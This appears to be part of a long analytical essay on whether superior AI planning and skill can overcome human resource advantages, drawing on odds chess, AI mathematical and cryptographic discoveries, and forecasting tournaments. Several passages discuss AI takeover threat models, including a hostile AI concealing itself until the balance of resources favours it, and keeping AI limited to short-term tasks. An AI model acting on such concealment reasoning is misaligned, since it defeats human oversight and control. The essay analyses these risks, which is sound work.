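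Here are the main results at knight and rook odds.

| Missing piece | Human's thinking time | Human side | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (2024) | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight (2025) | Classical (slow) | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1, 5, 2 |
| Rook (2025) | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
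| Rook (2025) | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players | 18, 8, 5 |

Benjamin's result comes from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. His match took place before the programs used search-contempt. Kaufman also reported three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Nakamura drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where players have about a minute each. He then lost two blitz matches, 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds.

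People do much better against Leela with more time, even when the handicap stays the same. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives early figures for knight odds, where Leela performed at about 2630 in rapid and 2700 in blitz, and in bullet won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none. At rook odds, it performed at 2909 against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, but at 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. The Lc0 project concludes that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans, compared with about 500 in normal chess, and that thinking time therefore matters more in odds games.

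That last step is doubtful, because the two groups of opponents were very different. Lc0 itself notes that Leela performs better against stronger players. Leela's settings treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417, which would make the gap 492 points, close to the normal figure. The early draws also show how a poor opponent model hurts results, since Leela drew with people it would probably have beaten.

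### The 2026 queen-for-knight challenge

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without one knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, most of whom had three minutes for the whole game. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with the extra second, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Even Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, had a losing record on his first day, and he said that earlier practice against the queen-odds program had helped.

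One second a move mattered because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often closed the position, so the human could not make progress without giving back material, and many players then failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead.

Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that people make silly oversights in fast games, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but that strong players rarely agree to play them for small prizes and cheating in them is harder to detect. He also said that people usually lose through a mixture of blunders and being gradually outplayed, although at full queen odds there is usually a fairly obvious blunder. Whittington's criticism applies to the blitz results, but much less to the slow games in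 Jerusalem.

Most of these figures come from the programs' developers. An independent analysis, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, warns that online results probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose harder odds, while those who keep losing play again. Many also copy Leela's fast pace even though they have time to think, and some may resign early because the games do not affect their ratings.

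### The exchange rate between skill and resources

titotal was right that a large enough advantage in resources defeats any amount of skill at chess, but the size of that advantage depends on how the stronger side plays. An amateur rated 1100 could beat Stockfish without its queen nine times in ten. Against the Leela program for queen odds, Lc0 estimated in December 2025 that a human needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even at blitz. In long games, it put the break-even rating at about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds.

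In 2024, the Lc0 project estimated that each point of missing material lowered Leela's performance by about 70 Elo points. It counted a queen as 9 points and a knight as 3, so moving from knight odds to queen odds would lower Leela's performance by about 6 × 70 = 420 Elo points. By this measure, a program that learned to exploit human errors gained the equivalent of several pieces, without necessarily becoming better at normal chess.

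The value of extra material also depends on how skilled its owner is. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost games in which their father, a strong player, started without a queen. If other resources work this way, having more of them is a smaller advantage than it appears for a side that does not know how to use them.

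### How far the results apply outside chess

Odds games are evidence that seeing everything an opponent does is not enough to keep people safe. Leela's opponents saw the whole board, knew the rules and knew roughly what Leela was trying to do. They lost because they could not work out the consequences of particular moves in time.

Leela's opponent model, however, rests on an enormous amount of evidence. The programs that imitate humans learned from records of human games, and Leela then played hundreds of thousands of training games against such programs. By December 2025 the odds programs had also played more than a million games online, which let the developers see what worked and adjust the settings. A planner in a new kind of conflict would have no such record. It might know a great deal about people in general, and one reader of titotal's essay argued that this knowledge would be an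 important resource for an AI trained on most of the world's information. But to use search-contempt's method, it would need to know how often people make a specific mistake in a specific situation. Activities that people repeat many times, such as fraud or sales, would supply better evidence of this than a war.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that Leela learned from the combined play of many people, and could in principle predict one player's mistakes better by studying that player's past games. An opponent with a long public record of games would then be at more risk than one without.

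The rules of chess restrict both sides. Leela cannot recruit its opponent's pieces, invent a new weapon or hide a move. titotal acknowledged that betrayal, new technology and secret information would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. But the human cannot switch Leela off or call for more pieces either, and titotal thought the combined armies of the world might have a far greater advantage over a newly discovered AI than an extra queen gives in chess.

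The challenge rules also barred humans from using a chess engine, and the organisers refused prizes to anyone they suspected of doing so. An engine could point out many of Leela's traps, since they rely on objectively mistaken replies. This supports Barak and Edelman's point that people would have AI tools too. titotal likewise suggested that a less intelligent AI that people could control, given more resources, might defeat a much more intelligent one they could not control.

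An odds game also begins with the handicap already in place, and both players know that they are opponents. Another reader of titotal's essay objected that a hostile AI would try to wait until the balance of resources had improved, rather than reveal itself when it was weakest. In that case, people would need to detect the conflict early to benefit from their initial advantage in resources.

Even beginners can use a large enough advantage. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had only ever played about 15 normal games of chess, took about nine attempts to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter kept trading pieces until Leela had so few left that they could check every move it could make.

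## Unforeseen solutions in mathematics, cryptography and software

In 2026, AI systems found proofs, attacks on ciphers and software flaws that specialists had missed, in some cases despite decades of looking. Mathematics and software offer more possibilities to check than a move in Go, which a player chooses from at most 361 points. A mathematician can use any concept from any branch of mathematics or invent a new one, and a large program can have a flaw in any of its millions of lines.

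Some of these discoveries may have needed new ideas, while others came from applying known methods more persistently than people had. Specialists could in principle have anticipated the second kind by working through the methods they already had, but doing so would not have given them a new idea.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much more than √x, or x^0.5. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies only that the error is at most about x^θ, for some fixed θ less than 1.

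There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20. The Riemann hypothesis would limit the error in the estimate to roughly 10^10. If θ were 0.8, for example, the weaker hypothesis would limit the error to roughly 10^16, less than 1% of the total. Before 2026, nobody had proved such a limit for any θ below 1.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version, according to the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

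The proof used hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, another number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered, so even people who knew those techniques well had not seen that they could lead to a proof.

The techniques were therefore known, but their combination was new. Finding such a combination might take unusual insight or just a great many attempts. A field with 1,000 techniques has about 166 million possible combinations of three. A finished proof does not show how many combinations failed before it.

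Dharna and colleagues describe a debate about whether AI can create new knowledge or only fill gaps between things it has learned. The quasi-Riemann proof suggests that filling gaps can create new knowledge, since it combined familiar ideas to settle a question that nobody could answer before.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests this may be mathematics' Move 37. It is hard to say what kind of route the proof took. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of computer code. A few days later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

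### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices that cryptographers use have hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem very hard. Cryptographers have used these problems to build post-quantum ciphers, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make the ciphers more efficient. Two standards from the US agency NIST use them: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

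On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several results that its AI had found about lattices. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. The table compares simple examples of the two kinds of growth, where n is the size of each structured component.

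| n | Exponential growth, 2^n | Quasi-polynomial growth, n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^144 |

The actual algorithm takes far more computation than the right-hand column shows, because the amount also rises steeply with the number of components, k. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The new algorithm also gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security.

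Specialists had considered this kind of discovery possible. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people in 2022 why NIST was relying on structured lattices, when larger keys would have let it use problems "less likely to admit some clever algorithm". Others had tried to find such an algorithm. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) discusses one unreviewed attempt and quotes a warning that earlier attempts had been incorrect or worked only in special cases. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes another attempt, from August 2026, which three researchers showed could not work.

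But attackers had gained little from the structure in practice. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical attacks ignored it and treated structured lattices as no easier to break than generic ones.

Just before publication, people could guess at the result without knowing how to obtain it. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title, which is a short code computed from the text. It is hard to recover the text from the code, but anyone can check whether a guess produces the same code. Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched, recovering all 16 words. Rumours had already revealed the general subject, which must have helped. Yet Aaronson, who knew the title, wrote that he would not know how the algorithm worked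 until Anthropic released the paper.

Ryan calls the result a new line of attack, and Aaronson expected it to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. The algorithm is therefore a better candidate for a new idea than the quasi-Riemann proof. But these are early judgements, and specialists may still trace it to older methods.

An earlier result seems to owe more to persistence than to new ideas. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that several copies of the model working together developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though the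 larger versions remained impractical to attack. According to zkSecurity, the attack used "known lattice tricks" and was enough to put HAWK out of contention.

CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the November attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Aaronson says, in a later comment reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that much may depend on whether anyone can add components more efficiently. Anthropic said that it had found no better quantum attacks on mainstream ciphers that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those ciphers. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, since no one can tell from published successes alone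 how often AI fails.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Both were of a kind that could let an outsider run their own code on a website's server, one of the most serious and best-known kinds of software flaw. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that one was about ten years old. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that OpenAI credits the security firm Calif with identifying one of the flaws using the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

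Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the flaws had been known since an outside security audit in 2024. PHP's engineers could not agree on a fix, because the options might break existing software or cause new problems. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server, and the few developers with the necessary expertise were busy, so work repeatedly stalled. The fix became urgent only in August 2026, after a review by AI companies.

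So the engineers had missed how much harm that flaw could do. AI safety frameworks that track only capabilities with a known path to severe harm could fail in the same way.

Little in the public accounts suggests that finding the PHP flaws required a new idea. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* argues that AI is making flaws cheaper and faster to find and reducing the need for scarce experts. That fits a project whose few experts had too little time. A flaw can survive for ten years in widely used software because nobody qualified has examined the code for long enough.

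### Foreseeing a kind of discovery but not the instance

Cryptographers knew that someone might find an attack on structured lattices, and PHP's developers knew that their software probably contained serious flaws. Both groups had foreseen the kind of discovery, but not the particular algorithm or route to harm. The quasi-Riemann proof is different because most mathematicians believed the statement was true but were wrong about what kind of proof it would need.

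People can sometimes protect themselves against an attack when they foresee only its general kind. Someone who suspects that a cipher will eventually be broken can replace it without knowing how the attack will work, provided that a substitute exists without the same weakness. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not publish their methods. Other organisations can still protect themselves by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move in several years' time but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027.

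The replacement could fail too, especially since NIST's main post-quantum standards use structured lattices. CIRG therefore recommends designing systems so that people can replace any one scheme quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. Suppose each of two schemes has a 5% chance of failing within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

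0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If both schemes used structured lattices, one discovery might break them together, and the second would add much less protection.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, similarly argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, rather than from an absence of known attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but CIRG gives much the same advice.

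Replacing a cipher cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. An attacker can store them and decrypt them years later, once a method becomes available. Ryan gives this as the reason organisations have adopted post-quantum encryption faster than post-quantum signatures.

Software is harder to defend in this way. Maintainers who know that PHP contains serious flaws still don't know which lines to change. Most websites could not switch to another language quickly, and the new language would have flaws of its own. Operators can still limit the damage by keeping backups and restricting what each server can reach. They can also disconnect, as companies and governments did when they took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the PHP fixes. Disconnecting works against an attack nobody has described, but few organisations could stay offline for long.

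The same difficulty arises with other systems of rules. Schneier's *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) treats tax avoidance as a form of hacking, in which people follow the rules in ways that lawmakers neither expected nor wanted. Lawmakers know that accountants will look for loopholes, and could use AI to look first. But they cannot close a loophole until someone has found it, and the tax code is harder to replace than a cipher.

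So a general forecast is most useful when it identifies something people can replace, isolate or do without, and much less useful when the only repair depends on the details of the attack.

### Verifying a proof without understanding it

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The author states the theorem, then supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

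People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd number", it would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. But a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it are usually far shorter than a difficult proof, so people checking the Riemann proof could concentrate on those and leave the 17 million lines to the computer.

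This division of labour makes checking very fast. McBurnett reports that the Lean community certified the Riemann proof within a day, although no human had read it through. He had also downloaded the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October and checked that they were internally consistent, though he says he did not understand any of them.

Alpöge tried to produce a version for humans, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

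In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, code that nobody can follow is not a proof. The definition is open to dispute, and the code does establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and they can now use all of those conclusions. But they lack an explanation that might help them solve other problems.

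The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants his field to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. The quasi-Riemann proof is further along in this process because number theorists have already explained it.

Defenders also need to understand why an attack works. They could verify a proof that an algorithm breaks one family of ciphers and still not know whether a small change to the algorithm would break a related family. To judge that, someone has to understand which features of the cipher the attack depends on. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the lattice results mean for the standards.

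Theoretical computer scientists have begun to treat the lack of understanding as a practical problem. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out experimental rules for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in the field. The conference's 99-member programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee worries that people who write papers this way could not answer basic questions about their work or say what researchers should try next. It is also worried about the number of submissions, which was about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

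The committee allows authors to use AI for research and writing, and reviewers to use it to help check whether a paper is correct. But each submission must include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and let reviewers reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk. An author who learned the ideas from an AI after it had finished the proof could still pass, because the video tests whether the author understands the result, not who found it.

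## How far ahead better planning can reach

People or computers could quickly check the mathematical proofs and software flaws that AI systems found in 2026. A company's ten-year strategy is harder to check, because its directors can learn whether it works only by following it. Barak and Edelman argue that this limits how much a better planner can gain. They expect AI to surpass people at tasks such as programming and hacking, but to have little advantage in long-range strategy over people who use AI.

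### Barak and Edelman's two firms

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a working program, a bridge design or a win at chess. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, involves many years and many other people.

In one thought experiment, two firms compete. A human chief executive runs the first with the help of AI engineers and advisers. At the second, AI does every job, including the chief executive's. An AI adviser at the first firm can defend its proposals in terms that people understand, for example by explaining that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy that has no short justification and shows no measurable progress along the way, so its board would have to trust it for years.

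Barak and Edelman doubt that strategies humans cannot anticipate would be worth much. An elaborate plan depends on the reactions of many people, on how others respond to those reactions, and on a good deal of chance. As people forecast further ahead, their errors grow until the most sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be average. Extra intelligence helps most with questions too hard for a simple rule but still possible to forecast.

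The advantage of long-term planning affects the risk of losing control of AI. Barak and Edelman say that for a takeover to happen, powerful AIs with long-term goals would have to exist and be so much more useful than short-term ones that anyone who did without them would fall far behind. If those who use only short-term AIs can keep up, people can restrict AI to short tasks and still defend themselves.

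Long-term planning may also be hard to learn. Suppose a program receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The program will reach the reward in about 37% of tasks with 100 steps (0.99^100), but in only about 0.004% of tasks with 1,000 steps. A company also can't rerun a decade to try a different plan, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position. When Barak and Edelman wrote, training with such delayed rewards had succeeded mainly in games. Developers have since used it to train AI agents for long programming tasks, so the obstacle is smaller than it looked, though a computer can still test the results of those tasks.

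A reader of the essay objected that scientists and engineers make long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. The reader added that many chief executives concentrate on the next quarter. If the reader is right, an AI that excelled at research might already need some of the long-range judgement that Barak and Edelman expect it to lack.

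### The cognitive scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table gives average scores by later occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
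| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman think politicians and chief executives make the longest-range decisions, yet both groups scored lower than doctors and lawyers. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average. They also doubt that companies would pay chief executives so much while overlooking cleverer candidates who would do better.

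The table is weak evidence for their conclusion. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, and larger firms presumably need longer-term plans and involve more people. Doctors and lawyers also have to complete selective university courses, which could raise their average score whether or not their work requires a higher one.

A job can also reward intelligence without going to the most intelligent people. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on nine unrelated traits, one of which is cognitive ability, and a company hires someone who is 3 standard deviations above average overall. On average, that person will be only 3/√9 = 1 standard deviation above average in each trait. An AI that is average in the other eight traits but 10 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability would have an overall score of 10/√9, or about 3.3, so it would be the better chief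 executive. This assumes that extra ability keeps helping at the same rate, which Barak and Edelman dispute. The Swedish scores can't be used to test this assumption, because hardly any human scores more than 3 standard deviations above average.

Some evidence suggests that extra ability keeps helping near the top of the human range. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a long-running American study of exceptionally able children. Within the top 1% of ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter later earned patents and 32% earned doctorates, compared with 3.8% and 20% of the lowest quarter. However, Barak and Edelman mostly count such successes in research and invention as short-term work.

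### How quickly forecasts fail in a chaotic system

The idea that forecasts have a limited range has a precise form in the theory of chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. If a forecaster's initial error is δ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is

δ × e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the forecast horizon:

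T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every day, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one. The horizon is then ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about 10 days. The next table shows how far the horizon would extend if the initial measurements were more accurate.

| Initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 10.0 days |
| 10 times smaller | 13.3 days |
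| 1,000 times smaller | 19.9 days |
| 1,000,000 times smaller | 29.9 days |

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as the standard example of logarithmic returns, with each tenfold improvement extending the forecast by only 3.3 days. They say that after about 10 days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on a location's past weather.

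Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). If forecast errors doubled daily, that extra day would be equivalent to halving the initial error. The gain is modest, but it gives people another day to evacuate.

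The formula assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works and is uncertain only about its present state. A forecaster with a poor model can also improve by learning better rules, so people may be well short of the limit even where one exists. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. People at the time could easily have concluded that the weather was impossible to predict.

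### Tasks with a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task in which even a superintelligence would have little room to outperform people. Some are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful player can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Others are so hard that nobody can do them well, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year.

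For the second kind, better instruments cannot remove the limit altogether. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and in some systems chaos can quickly amplify it to a visible scale. Heninger and Johnson think this may apply to people too. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if whole brains can too, nobody could reliably predict some human choices. A superintelligence would then find it harder to manipulate a person precisely for a long time. They acknowledge that how chaotic the brain is remains partly an open question.

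A planner may not need to predict individual events. For example, a fraudster who emails a million people does not have to know which of them will reply. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of many chaotic systems are predictable even when individual events are not, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

The comparison with weather is also imperfect because money, discoveries and computer chips can accumulate, whereas today's storm has almost no useful connection with the weather on a given day next year. A planner who cannot forecast the economy ten years ahead may still be confident that having more of these resources will help.

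### Succeeding without a long forecast

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* responds to the argument that chaos makes the future too unpredictable to plan far ahead. It accepts that no AI could prepare a single plan that covers every possibility, but argues that an AI could adjust its plans as events unfold. Expert game players don't work out a winning strategy before their first move either, and they beat novices by responding better as the game develops.

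The earlier example shows how much such corrections help. An error that doubles daily grows about a billionfold in 30 days if nobody intervenes. If a planner brings the error back to its starting level every day, it never more than doubles, however long the plan runs. But the planner must see what has gone wrong and correct it in time, which is harder if the plan is secret or includes an irreversible step. In a conflict, opponents also make corrections, and every adjustment the planner makes gives them another chance to notice the plan.

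A planner can also choose a plan that works tolerably well in many possible futures. Suppose there are five equally likely futures. A specialised plan yields 100 in one of them and 10 in each of the others, for an average of 28, while a flexible plan yields 40 in all five. The flexible plan is better unless the planner can forecast which future will occur. People already know the typical ways to stay flexible, such as saving money, keeping spare equipment and delaying commitments. In an unpredictable world, a long-range planner may therefore favour strategies that humans already know, even if its individual steps are surprising.

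Small, short-term advantages can add up to a large long-term one. A firm that gains 1% on an equal rival every week will be about 1.7 times the rival's size after a year and 13 times after five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports an extreme case from July 2026. The founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Each bet was on a particular event, so the AI needed no seven-month plan. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems had begun competing for the rest.

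Barak and Edelman can answer that people would use AI to gain the same short-term advantages. In that case, much depends on how quickly each side acts. If errors double daily, someone who relies on week-old observations has errors 2^7 = 128 times as large as those of an equally good forecaster who uses today's. A human chief executive who needs a week to consider each piece of AI advice could fall behind an AI that acts at once, although neither can see further ahead.

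Chess suggests that people may stop adding anything to AI's performance as it improves. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans would no longer contribute anything. Business changes more slowly than a chess game and has less definite goals, so people may remain useful there for longer.

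### A tournament for predicting successful ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared language models with people on a business question whose answer nobody yet knew. They selected 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds proposed products. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results.

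Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. For every pair of projects, shown in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons), each model predicted which would raise more. Its ranking ordered the projects by how often it picked them. A group of 346 managers shared the same set of comparisons. Three investors with MBA training instead ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without technology. The researchers registered every prediction before the fundraising ended.

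Each forecaster's accuracy was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. A second measure was the money raised by the five projects each forecaster ranked highest, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
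| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |

Several other models had correlations above 0.6. But Gemini's lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Luck may also have raised its score, since it was the best of about 20 models. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, though Gemini and the GPT-5 models were still among the best.

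The managers ranked most projects poorly but were good at spotting the few that raised a lot of money. An investor choosing five projects would have done better with the managers' advice than with that of any of the three experts. Gemini's ranking did better alone than when the researchers combined it with the best investor's, which gave a correlation of 0.67. This counts against Barak and Edelman's hope that people with AI would keep up, but only for simple averaging, since the people in the study could not question the model or learn from its reasons.

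The results were known within weeks and depended on how the public responded to a product description. No competitor reacted to the predictions, and nobody had to run the ventures afterwards. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to longer periods, more novel businesses or decisions that provoke a response from rivals. The models also judged other people's plans. Like TasteVal, the test of choosing research experiments, the study is evidence of good judgement over a short period, not of an ability to devise a strategy for the coming decade.

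### AI systems against professional forecasters

Larger forecasting tournaments cover politics, economics and other current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best AI bots with ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
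| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals had statistically significant leads in three of the first four seasons, but their lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be significant. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

In the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition, humans took the top two places in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading by 20 August. By mid-September an AI had won the Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a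 large part.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used statistical adjustments to compare them with systems answering later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had not taken part for two years. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

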